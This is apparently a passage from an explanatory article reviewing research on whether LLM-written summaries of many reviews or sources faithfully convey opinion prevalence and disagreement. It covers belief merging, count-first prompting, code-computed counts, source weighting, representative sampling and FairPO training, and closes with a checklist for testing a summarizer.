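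Rounding discards the size of the majority. If critic A had also disliked the plot, all three critics would have disliked it instead of two, but the winning verdict would have been the same. The model that writes the summary receives only the verdicts, which don't show how many critics disagreed unless there is a tie.

The table compares GPT-4.1's scores out of 10 for belief merging and for direct fusion of the reviews. "Disagreement" is the score for conveying conflicts between critics, and "prevalence" is the score for conveying how common each opinion was.

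| Model | Disagreement: fusion | Merging | Prevalence: fusion | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 1.31 | 6.62 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 6.83 | 6.23 |

The Llama models improved greatly, partly because direct fusion had sometimes failed altogether. For the film *The Words*, both models produced programming instructions instead of a summary. Merging replaces around 94 reviews per film with seven short sentences, so it may have helped these models mainly by making their task easier.

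GPT-5 did worse with merging on both scores, although its score for preserving positive and negative stances rose from 7.06 to 7.60. Its merging scores are probably for belief merging, judging by the order of the rows and the similar scores of a related method, but the layout of the published results leaves some doubt.

The prevalence scores are surprisingly high for summaries written without any counts. GPT-4.1 may have mistaken a contrast between aspects, such as good acting and a weak plot, for disagreement between critics. An obvious improvement would be to pass on the counts, as in "62 of 94 critics disliked the plot".

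### Asking the model to count first

An approach that takes less computation is to have the model count opinions before it writes. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) prompted a model to count the positive and negative reviews and then write a balanced summary that reflects those frequencies. They tested the prompt on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews. A third of the sets were evenly divided, and the rest were 75% positive or 75% negative.

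The table shows the percentage of summaries that an automatic measure classed as unfair, meaning that they underrepresented one side. In the last two columns, the prompt also included an instruction to think step by step.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Count first | Step by step | Step by step, count first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.6 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.7 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 51.4 |
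| GPT-4o | 55.4 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.2 | 59.7 | 58.2 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2 | 62.2 | 56.2 | 56.7 |

Asking the models only to count made four of the five slightly worse on this measure. Asking them to count and reason step by step helped all but the smallest model, though by less than 4 percentage points. More than half of the summaries were still unfair. In one example Huang and colleagues examined, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave its assessment without counting. The wording of the prompt may also be part of the problem, since a "balanced" summary of reviews that are 75% negative could mean one that is 75% negative or one that gives both sides equal space.

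The researchers also tested 900 sets of political tweets, mixed in the same proportions. With the ordinary prompt, the share of unfair summaries was between 66.4% and 66.7% for every model. Two thirds of the sets were lopsided, so we would expect this result if the summaries gave both sides similar space whatever the mix. The automatic measure may also be too crude to detect the differences. Asking for a count changed these figures by about 2 points at most when combined with step-by-step reasoning.

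Telling the model the true counts worked better than asking it to find them. Huang and colleagues included the condition with true counts as an upper limit, and it produced the fairest summaries overall.

### Counting with code

In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to give a model a count. They asked questions that depended on a total from long lists of OOLONG records. For example, a model had to choose "Handle Immediately" if more than 100 users had reported an error and "Continue Monitoring" otherwise.

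The model read all the records in one condition and, in another, received an estimate of the total from software that had processed them. The software used HyperLogLog, a compact method for counting distinct items, so several records from the same user counted once. This could also stop reprints of a review from counting several times, if someone had given all the copies the same identifier.

| Accuracy on 94 questions whose records fitted the model's input | Qwen 3.6 (35B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
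|---|---|---|
| Best result from reading the records | 57.4% | 79.8% |
| Supplied estimate | 96.8% | 100% |

Each question had two possible answers, so Qwen did only slightly better than guessing when it had to work out the total from the records.

Song and colleagues also let the models write a program to do the counting, and both models then answered all 1,200 questions correctly. With the estimate, Qwen answered 91.1% correctly and Gemma 99.3%, but they needed far less output. An exact count of a few dozen reviews is trivial to compute, so there is little reason to estimate it.

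Supplying a count helps only if the count is correct, because a model will usually carry a wrong count into its verdict. When the researchers replaced the correct counts with false ones that implied the opposite answer, Qwen followed the false counts 92.8% of the time and Gemma always did.

For reviews, the full procedure would be to label each review separately, merge duplicates, tally the labels with code and give the counts to the model that writes the summary. None of these studies tests the whole procedure. Song and colleagues took their labels from the dataset and asked for a choice between two answers, while Huang and colleagues supplied counts they already knew. Labelling real reviews is harder, but if the classifier's error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct the tally.

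### Giving some sources more weight

Some methods change how much each source counts. The meta-review system of Wang and colleagues uses GPT-4o-mini to rate how specific, rational, justified and plausible each reviewer's opinions are. When reviewers disagree about an aspect of the paper, the system reduces the weight of opinions that score below a threshold by up to half. It then multiplies each weight by a score for the quality of the whole review and gives the resulting weights to the model that writes the meta-review.

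Two people rated meta-reviews of 104 papers from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them. The weighted system averaged 4.56 for recognizing disagreement and 4.21 for resolving it. The best competing scores were 3.64 and 3.08. The numbers in the prompt seem to matter, because removing them reduced word overlap with the human meta-review more than shuffling the order of the opinions did.

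This method changes what the summary should reflect, as well as the summary itself. That suits peer review, but it would be wrong for estimating the Tomatometer, which fully counts a critic who hated a film even if they gave no good reason. Wang and colleagues also warn that their weights could play down a minority that has noticed an important flaw.

Filtering sources carries a greater risk of this kind. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) labels whether each medical article supports or opposes a claim, then combines the labels with the formulas of a random-effects meta-analysis. But it assumes the same variance for every article, so all the weights are equal and the pooled effect is the share of relevant articles that support the claim. It also drops articles that add a lot of disagreement, unless they score well for reliability. If nine articles support a claim and one opposes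 it, the method is most likely to drop the opposing one.

This filtering helped on medical exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B's best score on MedQA was 52.0% with filtered articles, compared with 49.6% with no articles and 44.5% with unfiltered ones. Removing dissent can help on an exam question because it has one correct answer, but a summary is supposed to report the dissent.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* makes a similar trade-off.

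The method in this 2025 paper drafts a summary from all the sources but one, splits it into claims, and checks whether each source supports or contradicts them. It scores the left-out source by how informatively that source agrees with the others, repeats this for every source, and writes the final summary only from those that score well. This may remove unreliable web pages, but with film reviews it could remove critics who honestly disagree.

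### Summarizing a representative sample

A system can give a model a small sample of reviews with the right proportions, so the model doesn't have to count hundreds of them. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) classify each opinion by sentiment, emotion and topic. They then pick 20 that match the mix of the full set, favouring the most informative ones on the main topics, and have GPT-5 summarize them.

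A sample chosen to match the full set's mix of positive and negative reviews reflects overall sentiment much more accurately than a random sample. If 70% of a large set of reviews are positive, the positive share in a random sample of 20 will typically be off by about 10 points. A matched sample of the same size can get within 2.5 points if the classifier labels the reviews correctly. But a complaint that appears in only 1% of reviews will probably still be left out.

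The samples used about 97.5% fewer tokens than the full sets. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the resulting summaries had an average similarity of 0.85 to 0.87 to GPT-5's summaries of all the opinions, compared with 0.77 for random samples. A sample can therefore save money without changing the summary's content much. But similarity to the full-set summary doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right, because that summary could itself be too positive, and two texts with opposite verdicts can still score as similar.

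### Training for fairness

Li and colleagues retrain the model instead of changing its input. Their method, FairPO, starts with one summary and finds which group of reviews it covers too much and which too little. It then removes a tenth of the documents from one group and generates a new summary, and repeats this for the other group. Of the three summaries, the one with the best Equal Coverage score becomes the preferred example and the one with the worst becomes the rejected example. Training makes the model more likely to write summaries like the preferred ones, with extra weight on examples that counteract the model's overall lean.

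The table shows the results on Amazon reviews, in percentage points. Lower is fairer.

| Model | Imbalance in one summary: before | After | Consistent lean: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.95 | 6.87 | 1.89 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.36 | 6.32 | 2.83 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.32 | 6.18 | 2.48 | 0.44 |

Training nearly eliminated the consistent lean, leaving about as much as random imbalances alone would produce. It improved individual summaries much less, so someone who reads only one would notice little change.

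Li and colleagues, too, used the same kind of measure to choose the training examples and score the results, so they asked people to compare 30 pairs of summaries from FairPO and a more standard form of preference training. People judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the other fairer in 9. Li and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but a simple sign test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the evidence is weak. FairPO also doesn't directly reward the correct overall verdict, which Equal Coverage can miss.

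### How to check a summarizer

Anyone who uses a summarizer can run a version of the researchers' tests on it:

1. Decide which average the summaries should convey, and assemble at least 50 sets of sources for which it is known. For reviews, mix real ones so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% are positive. Replace names and titles so that the model can't rely on a product's reputation.
2. Ask several people to read a sample of the summaries and estimate the share of positive reviews. Use an automatic measure for the rest only if it agrees well with them. If the summarizer selects among drafts, score it with a different measure from the one that does the selecting.
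3. Compare the estimates with the known shares. Calculate the average error and the slope as well as the correlation, which misses a constant bias.
4. Delete sources from one side. Removing five of the ten positive reviews from an evenly divided set of twenty lowers the positive share from 50% to 33%, so the summary should become about 17 points more negative. If single readings are typically off by 15 points, one pair of summaries shows little, but the average change over 50 pairs has a standard error of only about 3 points.
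5. Shuffle the sources and write a new summary for each of ten orders. Then write ten summaries without changing the order. If the readings have a standard deviation of 8 points with shuffling and 6 without it, the order accounts for $\sqrt{8^2-6^2}$, or about 5 points.

For clinical trials, some test sets should contain several inconclusive trials that add up to a clear effect, and others should contain one large trial that outweighs several small ones. These sets show whether the summarizer is just counting how many trials support each conclusion. Some sets should also contain very uncertain evidence, to check whether the summary reports that uncertainty.

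It is best to keep some test sets aside while adjusting prompts or settings, because a prompt tuned on a few examples may work only on those. The tests also need repeating whenever the model changes, because a fix that helped the old model may make its replacement worse. For example, belief merging greatly improved the small Llama models' scores for conveying disagreement but lowered GPT-5's.
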